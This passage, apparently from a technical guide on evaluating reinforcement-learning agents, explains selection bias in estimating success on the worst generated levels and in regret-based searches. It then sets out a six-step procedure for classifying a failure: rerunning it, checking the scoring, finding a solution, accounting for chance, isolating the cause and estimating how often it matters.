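### Why the worst levels look worse than they are

Valid levels can also look like failures because the agent was unlucky. In an example from Gilewicz and colleagues, an agent attempts each of 2,000 levels four times, and its true success rate is 0.5 on every level. By chance, it fails all four attempts on about 125 levels and succeeds exactly once on about 500. The worst quarter is then 125 levels with no successes and 375 with one, for an average observed success rate of 0.19. On new attempts at these 500 levels, the agent would succeed half the time.

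To avoid this bias, Gilewicz and colleagues use cross-fitting. They run every level in two separate passes of four attempts, pick the worst quarter of levels using the results from one pass, and measure success on those levels using the other. Then they swap the two passes. Rutherford and colleagues also use new attempts to measure worst-level success, for the same reason.

New attempts correct the measured success rate, but the program may still have picked the wrong levels. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 0.3 on a quarter of the levels and 0.6 on the rest. With four attempts per level, only about 56% of the levels in the apparent worst quarter are the hard ones. The average success rate there is about 0.17 in the attempts used to choose the levels, which is too low. New attempts give about 0.43, which is correct for the chosen levels but higher than the 0.3 on the hardest levels.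 More attempts per level would reduce both errors.

Searches that keep the highest estimated regret have the same bias. Suppose a reference policy and the tested team each have a 50% chance of scoring on any attempt in each of ten situations, so the true regret is 0 in all ten. If the program estimates regret from four attempts by each side, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.53. A program that replaces a stored situation whenever a new one has a higher estimate will keep collecting these lucky results. The tester can remove the bias by rerunning the final situations and reporting only the new estimates.

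Comparing two agents level by level requires similar care. Gilewicz and colleagues pool 40 attempts per level for each method. Even then, the measured success rates of two identical policies that succeed half the time would differ by chance by about nine percentage points on an average level. They therefore compare the observed differences with those expected from identical policies.

### Classifying a failure

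A tester can combine these checks into one procedure for each failure that a search finds:

1. **Rerun the level.** The tester saves the complete level, including any co-players, and runs the agent again with new random seeds. An agent that succeeds half the time has only about a 0.1% chance of failing ten new attempts in a row. If it now succeeds as often as it does on similar levels, the original failure was probably bad luck. If it fails only some of the time, the tester records the new success rate and continues.
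2. **Check the task and its scoring.** The tester confirms that the code runs, that the instructions are complete and that the scoring accepts a correct solution, including one that differs from the reference. If any of these checks fails, the level is broken. The tester should then check other levels from the same generator, since they may have the same fault.
3. **Look for a solution.** This can come from a path search, a person or another agent. It has to work within the same time limit and with the same co-players. If a complete search proves that no solution exists, the level is impossible. If nobody finds a solution but nobody can rule one out, the failure remains unresolved, and the tester reports it separately.
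4. **Check for guessing and chance.** If the level is one side of a fork, the tester should judge the agent by its average over all the levels that look the same, weighted by how often each occurs. If the level contains random events, the comparison should be with another policy's average result, not its best one.
5. **Find the cause.** The tester changes one feature at a time until the agent succeeds. Gilewicz and colleagues do something similar when they raise one terrain feature, such as the height of the stairs, while keeping the rest of the ground flat, and record the highest value at which the robot still succeeds half the time. If the agent seems capable but heads for the wrong place, the tester can score the same attempts against the suspected proxy goal.
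6. **Estimate how often it matters.** The tester works out whether the cause can occur in use, then measures the agent's failure rate on a fresh random sample of levels that contain it. If the cause can't occur in use, the weakness is real but irrelevant to that use. If it can, the tester reports how common the cause is and how often the agent fails when it is present, along with the level and a working solution.
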